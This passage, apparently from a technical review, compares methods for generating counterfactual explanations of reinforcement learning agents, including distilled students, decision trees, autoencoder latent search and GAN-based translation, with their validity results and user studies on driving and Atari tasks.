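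| Validity | Distilled student | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues | Saliency-guided generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 87–97% | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | 61–87% | Training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
| Pong | 76–92% | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |

The student was more reliable than the two older generators, although the method by Olson and colleagues had the best single result of the three on both the highway and Pong. The newer generator mostly did better than the student. It doesn't need a list of objects or a way to redraw the objects, but it does need the policy's weights to compute the saliency map.

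The paper also reports three measures of image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. The Inception Score is higher when a standard image classifier confidently recognises varied content. In the paper's table, the distillation method is first on FID in all nine combinations of task and algorithm, but behind on LPIPS in six and last on the Inception Score in all nine. This contradicts the paper's text, according to which the method leads on all three measures.

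The worse Inception Score and LPIPS results matter less than the mismatch between the text and the table. The classifier behind the Inception Score was trained on photographs, so its confidence about coloured rectangles on a road means little. LPIPS penalises any visible difference from the original, even when a car has to move for the action to change. The better FID score is also weak evidence, because the method draws its images from an object list in the simulator's style, so they should resemble real frames whether or not the situation makes sense.

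The sparsity figures have a similar problem because they count pixels. When a renderer moves one car, the road and the other cars stay unchanged. A generator repaints the whole picture, and even a slight change of shade counts as a changed pixel. In the *SAFE-RL* results, the saliency-guided generator changed 45% to 61% of the pixels in these tasks, and the two older generators changed 57% to 100%. Pixel counts therefore favour any method with a renderer. They also don't measure how many cars moved, and they can miss a change of speed, which may not alter the latest frame.

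Counting the student's features would be more informative, but the earlier version does this confusingly. It defines sparsity as the largest number of features the search may change, which is a setting and not a result. It then reports that sparsity never exceeds 2% for PPO. Changing one of the 24 driving features would be about 4%, so the 2% in the table is probably meant to be two features.

### The claimed guarantee of plausibility

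In the earlier version, Samadi and colleagues describe their method as the first to guarantee plausible counterfactuals for policies. In the later version, they still say the method ensures plausibility. They argue that the search changes meaningful quantities such as a car's position, whereas a generator creates an image from scratch. They show a generated Pong frame with two paddles for the same player, which a renderer with one paddle per player would never draw.

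This rules out noise and duplicated objects, but the loss only has terms for the action and the distance, so the search can still produce impossible states. If two cars are 20 and 25 metres ahead in the same lane, moving the farther one 5 metres closer puts both in the same place, and the loss adds no penalty for the overlap. The search can also place a car across two lanes or give it a speed no car could reach. If the Pong student receives the ball's position in four successive frames, the search can move the ball in one frame but not the others. The final check does not catch these errors, because a teacher outputs an action even for an impossible image.

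A developer could add limits to the search. DiCE already accepts simple ranges, such as a maximum speed, but a minimum distance between two cars depends on both cars' positions, so it needs an extra term or constraint. The simulator could also reject states in which cars overlap.

Even plausible counterfactuals can be puzzling. In one example, an A2C agent accelerates, and the counterfactual for slowing down adds a car in front and another behind, each about to change lanes. Samadi and colleagues see this as a sign that the policy is rational. The car in front is a good reason to slow down, but the one behind is not an obvious reason, and the search may have added it unnecessarily. In another example, a DQN agent slows down when a nearby car is further away, which they take as evidence that the policy needs more training. If the teacher does slow down in the redrawn scene, its behavior there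 is odd. But the search used the student to find that scene, and a closer, more sensible counterfactual may exist for the teacher.

### Object lists and renderers

The method works only where a developer can convert images to objects and back. Driving simulators and simple games provide both conversions, but a camera on a real car provides neither. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training networks to do the conversions, but those networks could produce unrealistic images, which the renderer avoids.

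*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) offers a way to avoid the object list by splitting the activations inside an image-based policy into a small number of recurring patterns, which serve as human-readable concepts for the distilled copy. A counterfactual search could change the strength of a concept, but testing the result on the original policy would still require an image that contains the changed concept.

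### Decision trees as copies

The copy can also be a model other than a neural network. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* had already converted game frames into an object-like description and trained an interpretable model on it to imitate the agent. Many such copies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests such as "is the gap below 20 metres?". A search can get the boundaries between actions directly from the tree.

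*Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to two PPO policies, one that balances a pendulum and one that docks a ship. The simplified copy is a *linear model tree*, which divides the states into regions and has a separate linear formula for the action in each. The algorithm starts with the region that contains the factual state, moves on to those nearest to it in the tree, and solves a small optimisation problem in each to find an altered state. It then runs the original network on each altered state and reports the network's action.

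This is fast enough for live use. Over 250 states, an explanation took 0.21 seconds on average for the pendulum, with 220 regions, and 0.036 seconds for the ship, with 312. Reporting the network's own action also means that the explanation is always true of the network, although the action may not be the one the user asked about. As with the neural student, Gjærum and colleagues cannot tell whether a better counterfactual exists. The order of the search adds to this problem, because they assume that regions close together in the tree contain similar states. If the first question is whether the gap is below 20 metres, gaps of 19.9 and 20.1 lie on opposite sides of the whole tree. (As printed, their objective also subtracts the number of changed features from a loss to be minimised, which would reward changing more of them.)

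Even a few meaningful features can describe an impossible state. The pendulum's state consists of its speed and the two coordinates of its free end, which must lie on a circle. Changing only one coordinate takes the end off the circle, unless it moves to the mirror-image position, so a preference for sparse changes leads to impossible states. When Gjærum and colleagues described the position by its angle instead, every counterfactual was feasible. They also suggest adding the equation of the circle as a constraint. For the ship, which has eight features, they expect independent features to be much harder to find, and some of the dependencies may be unknown.

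*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) raises the same objection to model trees for robots and attributes the infeasible scenarios to the lack of an explicit causal model.

A later application, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025), looks for the nearest change that leads a decision tree to a different action. Over 100 random simulations, the nearest counterfactual for a randomly chosen action changed 1.63 features on average. The paper treats this low number as evidence of fidelity, but a tree whose counterfactuals change few features can still disagree with the policy it copies. On lap 10 of the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix, the explanation for an early stop for soft tyres was that the car needed to complete 4.503 more laps. The explanation holds tyre wear and the gaps to other cars fixed, but driving those laps would wear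 the tyres further and change the gaps.

Samadi and colleagues instead collect many counterfactuals from the student first, convert each into times to collision with the cars ahead and in the neighbouring lanes, and then fit a tree to extract rules. Counterfactuals are useful here because they lie near the boundaries between actions, where ordinary driving data may be scarce. In one rule from the earlier version, the agent moves left if a collision is less than 4.23 seconds away in its own lane, less than 3.5 seconds away on the right and more than 10.48 seconds away on the left. The later version gives the last condition as "less than", so the agent would move left even when a collision there was imminent.

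A tree fitted to a deep policy can also perform arbitrarily worse than the original, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* warns. One cause is that a small mistake takes the tree into states the original never visits, where it has no training examples and makes more mistakes. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reduces this build-up with the DAgger algorithm, which repeatedly adds states the tree visits to those the original policy visits. The combined data may still lack the altered states that a counterfactual search produces, but a developer with a renderer could add these too. Each rejected counterfactual already comes with the original policy's action, so it could serve as a training example for the next copy.

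### Searching the original policy

With a renderer, researchers can also test altered object lists on the original policy, without the simplified copy, as Remman and Lekkas do with the shapes around their robot.

*STACHE* also avoids copies, because a copy can behave differently from the original policy. It starts at the factual state and works outwards by one unit of change at a time, checking which action the policy takes in each state. This guarantees that it finds the closest counterfactuals. It also finds the connected group of states around the factual state in which the action stays the same. In one taxi example, this group had 125 states under a fully trained policy, which drove south to the passenger, but only the factual state under a half-trained policy, which drove the wrong way.

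The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly with distance. With 24 whole-number features that can each go up or down, 48 states lie one unit away, 1,152 lie two units away and 221,952 lie four units away. An exact search is infeasible for most driving scenes, where positions are also continuous.

For image-based agents, *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) removes regions that a learned map marks as important and observes how the original agent responds. In Super Mario Bros, the agent no longer chose to jump right when a brick was removed, but removing the ground behind Mario did not change its action. This method needs no copy of the policy or list of objects, but it can only test removals, not changes such as moving a car closer.

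The student's main advantage over these alternatives is that it provides a gradient with respect to the objects, which the original policy and a typical renderer do not. Samadi and colleagues compared their method only with image generators, so their results do not show whether the benefit of the gradient outweighs the student's errors in copying the policy. Recent work has not tested this, and the four methods in the 2026 library by Gajcin and colleagues do not include distillation. A fair test would run a gradient search on the student and a genetic search on the teacher, using the same object lists and renderer, and compare how far their accepted counterfactuals are from the original.

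## Gradient search in a compressed representation of the state

Samadi and colleagues' search on a simplified policy needed a list of the objects in the scene and a program to redraw them. An autoencoder, a neural network trained here on recorded frames, can replace both. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, a point in the latent space, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an image. A search can move this point by gradient steps until the policy's output changes, as REVISE does for classifiers, and the decoder then draws the altered state.

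Altmeyer and colleagues cover the search over features and the search over a latent space with one loss:

yloss(M(g(z′)), y⁺) + λ · reg(g(z′))

Here z′ is the point the search moves, M is the model, y⁺ is the desired output, and reg stands for the distance and any other penalties. In Wachter's search, g leaves z′ unchanged, and in a latent search, g is the decoder. In both cases, M receives g(z′) as its input.

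A decoder reliably produces sensible images only from codes similar to those it was trained on. Suppose an autoencoder compresses each frame of Space Invaders to a single number, its code, which is near 1 when the ship is on the left and near 5 when it is on the right. If no training frame has a code near 3, the decoder may turn a 3 into a ship in the middle, two faint ships or no ship at all. Researchers call these gaps between training codes "holes". The usual remedy is to add a loss term that pushes the codes toward a chosen distribution, such as a bell curve, which leaves fewer gaps.

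### From a policy network to an altered frame

Olson and colleagues built the first generator of this kind for reinforcement learning. They split a trained policy network before its last layer. The first part, A, turns the state s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s), and the second part, π, turns z into a probability for each action.

They then train three more networks on recorded play. The encoder E compresses the current frame to 16 numbers. The generator G draws a frame from these 16 numbers and the policy's action probabilities. The discriminator D tries to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone. Their losses, averaged over the recorded states, are:

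- reconstruction: ‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖²
- discriminator: ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖²
- adversarial: −λH(D(E(s)))

H is the entropy of D's prediction, which is highest when D gives every action the same probability.

With the reconstruction loss alone, G learned to ignore the action probabilities because E(s) already contained everything needed to redraw the frame. The adversarial loss trains E to leave out information that would reveal the action, so G has to get it from the probabilities. The idea comes from Fader Networks, which can encode a flower's shape and background separately from its color and then redraw the flower in another color, with the action here taking the place of the color.

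The weight λ controls how much the generated frame depends on the action. When λ is low, a new action barely changes the frame, and when it is very high, the frame becomes distorted. Olson and colleagues used 50 for most agents. To keep the generator from dropping small objects, they also ignored the error of any pixel within 2 of its correct value on a scale of 0 to 255. Otherwise, tiny errors across the background would outweigh the error from omitting a bullet, which covers only a few pixels.

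G generates a counterfactual image from the original 16 numbers and new action probabilities. Olson and colleagues choose these probabilities with a gradient search, which finds more typical values than simply setting the target action's probability to 1. The policy may never be that certain, so G could produce a poor image from that value.

This search needs a latent space with few holes, so a *Wasserstein autoencoder* is trained to compress z from 256 numbers to 128. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the difference between the distribution of its codes and a chosen distribution. The compression lost little that mattered for play, since the agent's average score stayed the same when it chose its actions from the reconstructed z.

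### The latent loss beside Wachter's

With E_w and D_w for the encoder and decoder of the Wasserstein autoencoder, the search looks for the point z_w that minimises

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

where π(D_w(z_w), a′) is the probability of the target action.

| | Wachter | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the search moves | The input | A point of 128 numbers representing the policy's internal state |
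| Output term | Squared error | log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target action |
| Distance | Sum of absolute changes, scaled by MAD | Squared straight-line distance in the latent space |
| Weight on the output term | λ, which rises until the output matches | None |
| What the model evaluates | The altered input | The latent point, before any image exists |
| Result | The altered input | Action probabilities for the generator |

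A user can choose the target action a′ because it is part of the loss, though Samadi and colleagues criticise the method for not allowing this.

The output term, log(1 − p), where p is the target action's probability, is awkward for gradient search because its gradient is weakest at the start, when the action is improbable, and strongest after the action has already changed. The term falls at a rate of p as the network's raw score for the target action rises. Cross-entropy, by contrast, has its strongest gradient when p is low.

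Suppose the target action starts with a probability of 3%, and each unit of movement raises its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 4. The probability passes 50% after 0.87 units. But the loss has a local minimum at 0.08 units, where the probability is about 4%, and its global minimum is at 1.98 units, where the probability is about 99%. A search in small steps can therefore stop almost where it began, while a search that gets past the first minimum can go more than twice as far as necessary. A larger weight on the output term would prevent the early stop but increase the overshoot. Olson and colleagues report that many target actions left the image unchanged, and early stops may be part of the reason.

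The search affects the image only through the action probabilities, of which Space Invaders has six. Two latent points with the same probabilities therefore produce the same image, however far apart they are. The image stays close to the original mainly because of the 16 numbers from E, and the distance term contributes little.

One of the paper's ablations supports this reading. Olson and colleagues left out the Wasserstein autoencoder and the gradient search, and instead set the target action's probability 1% above that of the agent's own choice. The resulting images were as good as the full method's and showed a small but meaningful change, although the agent may not typically produce such probabilities.

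Removing the encoder and discriminator worsened the results more. With only z as input, the generator reconstructed real frames accurately but produced unrealistic ones after the search had changed z, as expected in a space with holes.

### Whether the images look real

Olson and colleagues used that stripped-down version as the baseline in their first user study. They recruited 30 people without expertise in machine learning, who played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images in random order on a scale from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images came from the game, ten from the full method and ten from the baseline.

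The average rating was 4.97 for the real frames, 4.00 for the full method and 1.93 for the baseline. The difference between the full method and the real frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458), but this does not show that the images are equally convincing. The gap of almost one point on a six-point scale suggests that the generated images are less convincing, and Olson and colleagues describe them as close to real but imperfect. The study shows that the full method is far better than a plain search on z.

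### Spotting an agent that cannot see its own ship

The second study tested whether the images help people find a flaw in an agent. Olson and colleagues trained a normal agent and a flawed one that could not see its own ship, because they masked the strip of the screen containing it. They had tried other flaws, but most were too easy to spot. For example, an agent that could not see the bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. The agent that could not see its ship needed 160 million training steps to score about as well as the normal agent, and people could not tell the two apart by watching.

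The 60 participants played the game and watched one video of each agent. They then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 game situations, ten per agent. For each situation, they saw the original frame, a counterfactual frame and an image highlighting the differences, and noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own notes, they answered the two questions again.

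Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The others saw the real frame, out of the 25 million recorded steps, that was closest in z and had a different action.

| Explanations shown (30 people each) | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the exact flaw before | Named it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

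Random guessing would get both answers right 12.5% of the time, so the recorded frames helped very little with naming the flaw. The drop from 63% to 47% was not significant (p = 0.14).

The paper gives the improvement with generated frames as p = 0.0011 in one place and p = 10⁻⁹ in another. It uses a test for independent groups, although the same people answered before and after. A paired test gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many people switched in each direction, so the improvement is still significant. The paper also reports that the recorded frames significantly improved detection of the flawed agent, but this is inconsistent with its own counts.

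The recorded frames probably failed because the search measured closeness in z. The flawed agent has no direct view of its ship, so two frames can have almost the same z with the ship in different places. The nearest neighbour therefore often showed the ship in a different place, which made the ship look important to an agent that could not see it. The generated frames never changed the ship's position. A nearest-neighbour search that compared pixels might have been a stronger baseline.

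Some choices also favored the generated frames. Olson and colleagues doubled λ to 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see. For the generated frames, they picked the target action that required the largest move in the latent space, because the nearest one often changed nothing. For the recorded frames, they picked the action of the closest neighbour, because larger changes would have made the frames look even less like the original. Both ways of picking the target action are reasonable, but they mean the study compared two complete procedures, not just two sources of images.

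### Whether the images change the action

The search computes the action probabilities from the latent point, and the generator learns only indirectly what kind of frame corresponds to them. No loss in the method requires the policy to pick the target action when it receives the generated image.

Huber, Olson and colleagues measured the images' validity, meaning how often they have the intended effect. Validity was 20% to 28% for three Pacman agents, which had five actions, and 17% to 18% for the two Space Invaders agents, which had six. If all actions were equally common, images unrelated to the target would succeed 20% of the time in Pacman and 17% in Space Invaders, so most of these results are close to chance.

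Huber and colleagues argue that the images could still expose the flawed agent because E keeps whatever is irrelevant to the action and the generator redraws it unchanged. On this view, the participants learned from the images which objects matter to the agent, but little about what would make it act differently.

Other tests gave much higher validity, including the 71% to 96% that Samadi and colleagues measured in Pong. High validity can be misleading too. Their *SAFE-RL* paper reports that the method changed the action in every test case in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man by producing the same scenes repeatedly. A generator that memorises one suitable scene per action would score 100% without explaining anything about the original state.

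Part of the disagreement may come from the number of frames. The policy takes four frames, but the generator produces only the current one, so anyone who tests the image on the policy has to supply the other three. Huber and colleagues used four identical copies of the generated frame, which show no motion. The mismatch also affects training, because the action probabilities depend on motion that a single frame does not show.

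The method failed for all three agents in the roundabout test because training did not converge. Samadi and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute this to the large number of pixels. But their highway images are the same size, and the method converged there, so something else about the roundabout must have contributed.

Small objects can still be missing from the counterfactuals despite the adjusted loss. Saulières shows a Ms. Pac-Man counterfactual for moving left in which Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing. Olson and colleagues report that shots sometimes disappear in Space Invaders, and they expect the same problem to matter in games like Pong.

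The method also requires access to the policy's internal layers and gradients, which a developer has but an outside auditor often lacks. In the tests by Huber and colleagues, the search took 6.2 seconds on average for the normal Space Invaders agent, but between 0.02 and 0.57 seconds for the other four.

### Searching for a change of outcome

Yeh and colleagues ask what would change the agent's prospects instead of its next action. They use three outcome variables:

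- value, the return that the agent expects;
- confidence, which is high when the policy strongly prefers one action;
- riskiness, the gap between the best and worst results that the agent expects from its available actions.

In one example, a person tests whether a self-driving car recognises danger by checking whether adding jaywalkers to the scene raises the car's riskiness.

Their network is a *variational autoencoder*, which encodes each observation as a small region of the latent space and penalises codes that stray from a bell curve. They add a predictor for each outcome variable and train everything together, so that the latent space reflects both what a scene looks like and how the agent rates it. The method needs recorded observations and outcomes but not the policy's weights. Because the outcomes are the agent's own estimates, someone with access to the agent has to record them.

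Each step of the gradient search makes two moves:

z ← z + sλ₁∇y(z)

z ← z − λ₂∇‖x′ − x″‖

In the first, y(z) is the predicted outcome, and s is 1 to raise it or −1 to lower it. In the second, x′ is the observation decoded from z, and x″ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x′. The anomaly score is also based on the difference between x′ and x″, so reducing that difference should make the scene more plausible.

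The search stops once the predicted outcome has changed enough, or after 1,000 steps. Confidence and riskiness have to change by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and value by two standard deviations. Unlike Wachter's loss, this procedure has no distance term, so the result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops at the first valid point.

The alternative is to interpolate. Yeh and colleagues find the most similar recorded state with the wanted outcome, then move in a straight line through the latent space from the original state towards the recorded one. They stop at the first point where the predicted outcome has changed enough and make one adjustment for plausibility. (As printed, the formula for the line does not end at the recorded state, which must be a mistake.)

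Tests of both methods used Cartpole, Canniballs and a custom StarCraft II scenario in which the agent attacks an enemy base. Each method received 600 queries per environment. In the table, "difference" is the number of changed categories plus the sum of the scaled changes in numerical features.

| Environment | Method | Difference from original | Anomaly score | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
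| Cartpole | Nearest recorded state | 1.28 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Cartpole | Interpolation | 0.86 | 0.07 | 50% |
| Cartpole | Gradient | 0.99 | 0.31 | 98% |
| Canniballs | Nearest recorded state | 1,755 | 0.00 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Interpolation | 5 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Canniballs | Gradient | 19 | 12.56 | 99% |
| StarCraft II | Nearest recorded state | 1,746 | 7.52 | 100% |
| StarCraft II | Interpolation | 1,235 | 30.38 | 67% |
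| StarCraft II | Gradient | 83 | 33.73 | 97% |

The gradient search found counterfactuals for almost every query, but they were the least plausible in all three environments. Interpolation produced counterfactuals that were closer to the original state and more plausible in the two simpler environments, but it found them for fewer queries. In StarCraft II, its counterfactuals stayed close to the recorded state, so they differed from the original in over a thousand features.

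The plausibility adjustment helped interpolation much more than it helped the gradient search. In StarCraft II, it cut the number of anomalous scenes from 20 to 4 for interpolation, but only from 48 to 46 for the gradient search. This may be because interpolation tries several sizes of adjustment and keeps the best, while the gradient search uses a fixed size.

Training the outcome predictors together with the autoencoder made a larger difference. When Yeh and colleagues trained the autoencoder first and the predictors afterwards, the gradient search without the adjustment produced 107 anomalous scenes, up from 48 with joint training, and answered 81% of queries, down from 97%. This version of the search matches xGEMs, an earlier latent search that Joshi and colleagues built for classifiers. Joint training did not improve everything, since interpolation changed fewer features with separate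 training.

All these figures depend on the same autoencoder that produces the counterfactuals. A query counts as answered when the network's predictor shows a large enough change, and nobody checks the new state with the agent. Yeh and colleagues give the predictors' mean squared error as under 0.1, which allows a typical error of up to about 0.3, while the required change is only 0.5 for two of the three outcomes. The anomaly score comes from the same network, and the adjustment directly reduces that score. The manual labels for StarCraft II scenes are a partial check on plausibility, but there is no such check on validity. Yeh and colleagues also did not test whether the explanations help people.

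### Latent search and diffusion since 2025

Holes remain a problem in recent work. In *Play Like Champions*, Białecki, Mastalerz and Zhou (2026) trained a variational autoencoder on 23,305 professional StarCraft II replays to show human players how they could have won a lost game. They explain people's play rather than a policy, but use a similar search. Their gradient method raised the predicted chance of winning to at least 50% for every test replay. A method based on optimal transport, which moves each point gradually towards nearby winning games, did so for 84% of them.

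The gradient method achieved this by leaving the regions where real games lie, even though its loss rewarded staying in them. Its paths had an average density score of −4.63, compared with −2.80 for optimal transport, where a lower score means fewer winning games nearby. Białecki and colleagues conclude that the gradient method probably exploits weaknesses in the classifier that predicts the winner. If so, a latent search can produce adversarial examples, like a search over pixels, although the decoded result may look more natural.

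For images, researchers have largely moved from autoencoders to *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that diffusion models produce sharper images than variational autoencoders and are more stable to train than adversarial networks. To make a counterfactual, the method adds noise to the original image until some of its details disappear. The model then removes the noise, and at each step the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the target class.

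An ordinary classifier is unreliable on the noisy intermediate images in the diffusion process. DiME therefore estimates a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per counterfactual. Oueslati and colleagues instead build the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of human-readable concepts.

A policy trained on clean game frames would have the same difficulty with noise. A diffusion model would also have to alter four frames consistently and avoid erasing small objects, such as bullets, along with other details. No one appears to have published a diffusion-based generator that finds states in which a trained policy would act differently.

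The closest work in reinforcement learning, *Look Back* (2026), uses a diffusion model of the game Chrome Dino to predict what would have happened after a different action, keeping the random events of the original run. It does this to train better policies, and does not search for a state that would have led to the other action.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) look for such a state without a gradient search. Their agent already learns a *world model*, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. They train a second model on the same recordings in reverse order to predict the earlier state from the later one and the action between them. When a user names the action they expected, the forward model predicts the state it would have led to. The reverse model then predicts the state that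 should have come before, and a decoder draws it.

They tested this with 70 people and an agent that makes coffee in a simulated world. In each of four scenarios, someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to identify the change that caused the problem. Those who saw the generated images identified the causes more accurately than those who saw only a video and snapshots. They also reported more trust and satisfaction and less mental effort.

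The task suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agent on a fixed layout, where nothing was moved or removed, and the reverse model learned from recordings of that training. It therefore tends to draw the original layout, which participants needed in order to see what had changed. However, the reverse model learns which states came before an action in the recordings, and the policy might not choose that action in a state the model generates, partly because the agent may have taken some actions at random during training. A user would still have to run the policy on the generated state to know whether the counterfactual is valid.

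## Translating the state with an image generator

Wachter's search and the latent search by Olson and colleagues solve a new optimisation problem for every state they explain. The alternative is to train one network, G, that takes a state s and a target action a′ and outputs a counterfactual state s′ = G(s, a′) in a single pass. The optimisation then happens during training, which adjusts G's weights to lower the average loss over many recorded states and target actions.

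Samoilescu and colleagues trained such a network to explain classifiers. Methods that explain policies usually use a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) instead; three of the five altered-state methods in Saulières's survey do. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both.

The single pass is fast, but training is slow, and each new version of the policy needs a newly trained generator. In the bike-sharing test by Gajcin and colleagues, training took about 16 hours and the fastest search took 35 seconds per state, so the generator saved time only after roughly 1,650 explanations. A low average loss also doesn't guarantee a good answer for any particular state, and the generator can't keep trying until the action changes, as a search can.

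### From X-rays to actions

Some GANs translate images from one domain to another, for example by turning a horse into a zebra while leaving the background alone. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out that a counterfactual image must similarly change the features that determine the class and preserve the rest.

Mertes and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, with a classifier that detects signs of pneumonia. CycleGAN, an ordinary image-translation network, learned to convert healthy lungs to diseased ones and back, but only 37.75% of its images changed the classifier's output. The classifier labelled 91.7% of real test images correctly, so its errors cannot explain most of the failures. The translated images presumably lacked the features the classifier relied on. Mertes and colleagues then added a loss that penalises the generators whenever the classifier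 does not assign a translated image to the other class, which raised the share to 94.68%. Their method is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026).

Huber and colleagues adapted the method to policies and called the result GANterfactual-RL. They group recorded states by the action the policy takes in them and treat each group as a domain. In one example, a Pacman agent does not take the shortest path to a pill. In the counterfactual state, a nearby ghost is gone and the agent takes that path, which suggests that it had been avoiding the ghost rather than overlooking the path.

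CycleGAN needs a separate generator for every ordered pair of domains, which means 20 generators for five actions and 30 for six. Huber and colleagues therefore used StarGAN, which Choi and colleagues (2017) built to change hair colour, age and expression in photographs of faces. It needs only one generator because it takes the target domain as an extra input. Huber and colleagues kept most of its settings but left out the training step that flips half of the images from left to right. Unlike a flipped face, a flipped Pacman frame may show an impossible state or call for a different action.

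### The loss terms beside Wachter's

The discriminator in GANterfactual-RL has two outputs. D_src is a score that should be high for real frames and low for generated ones. D_cls estimates the probability of each action, and learns to do so from the actions that the policy took in the recorded states. The generator minimises the average of

−D_src(s′) − log D_cls(s′, a′) + 10 ‖s − G(s′, a)‖₁

where a is the original action and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The table compares these terms with Wachter's loss and with SAFE-RL, the later generator by Samadi and colleagues.

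| Purpose | Wachter | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | Squared error of the model's output | Cross-entropy of D_cls, a learned copy of the policy | Cross-entropy of the policy itself |
| Stay close | Distance between x and x′ | Error after translating s′ back to s | The same error, plus a penalty on changes outside salient regions |
| Look realistic | No term | Discriminator's score | Discriminator's score |

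GANterfactual-RL never runs the policy on generated frames during training, so it needs only recorded states and actions. Huber and colleagues could therefore apply it to agents trained with three different algorithms. The drawback is that the generator learns to produce frames that D_cls classifies as the target action, but the policy may choose a different action for those frames.

The third term only indirectly keeps s′ close to s. To recover the original frame from s′, the generator has to preserve whatever the action does not determine, such as which pills Pacman has already eaten. But the term measures whether the generator can undo a change, not how large the change is. A generator that swapped two ghosts of different colours, then swapped them back when reconstructing the frame, would have a reconstruction error of zero.

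### Results on Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared their generator with Olson and colleagues' method on three Pacman agents with different rewards and on the two Space Invaders agents from Olson's study. They report sparsity as the share of colour values left unchanged. The table shows the share changed instead, so lower is better.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Share changed, GANterfactual-RL | Share changed, Olson and colleagues |
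|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded most for blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 27% | 67% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 30% | 68% |
| Pacman, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% | 55% | 68% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 53% | 17% | 4% | 6% |

GANterfactual-RL was better on every measure and took 0.011 to 0.013 seconds per image. Its validity was well above the 17% to 20% that images unrelated to the target would achieve, but for two of the five agents, more than half of its counterfactuals were invalid. The Space Invaders figures are not directly comparable with the Pacman ones because Huber and colleagues did not balance the actions in the Space Invaders datasets or remove all duplicates, in order to match Olson's set-up.

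Some of the failures probably come from training on single frames, which show no motion. If a ghost in the same place is approaching in one recording and retreating in another, D_cls cannot learn to tell the two apart, and the generator cannot learn which change would matter.

In the examples that Huber and colleagues show, their generator moved the ship for the normal Space Invaders agent but not for the agent that could not see the ship. The same clue helped participants in Olson's study find the flawed agent, though Huber and colleagues did not repeat that study.

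### What people learned from the images

Huber and colleagues instead asked whether counterfactuals help people understand what an agent is trying to do. Participants saw five important game situations for each Pacman agent and named up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point for an agent if they picked the object its reward emphasised and no other object except Pacman. One group saw only the original frames and the agent's actions. The other two groups also had a slider that blended each frame into a counterfactual from one of the two methods.

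| Group | Participants | Understanding, out of 3 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 | Not significantly higher than in either other group |

The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents better than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001). Its advantage over the group with Olson's images is less certain, because the p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a correction for the three comparisons in this task.

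Excluding participants may also have favoured GANterfactual-RL by leaving its group with more careful people on average. Each group began with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues removed those who never looked at the counterfactuals, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without counterfactuals, where the first criterion did not apply.

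In a second task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual improved their choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of Pacman. The agent rewarded for survival lasted 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the one that chased blue ghosts scored 2,036 points in 708 steps. Someone who recognized that the survival agent avoids ghosts could still wrongly expect it to score more.

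Participants who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were less satisfied than those who saw none, and some complained about visual artefacts. Huber and colleagues report only that the group was "not more satisfied" (p = 0.996), but their test was one-sided, and the same data tested in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.004. In the X-ray study by Mertes and colleagues, counterfactuals did improve satisfaction and trust, but the comparison was with two kinds of saliency map rather than with no explanation.

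### Limiting the change with a saliency map

Samadi and colleagues attribute the artefacts to a lack of guidance about where to make changes. SAFE-RL gives the generator a saliency map m, which assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to its influence on the policy. The generator then pays a penalty for changing pixels with low values:

Σ |s − s′| · (1 − m), summed over all pixels in the four frames

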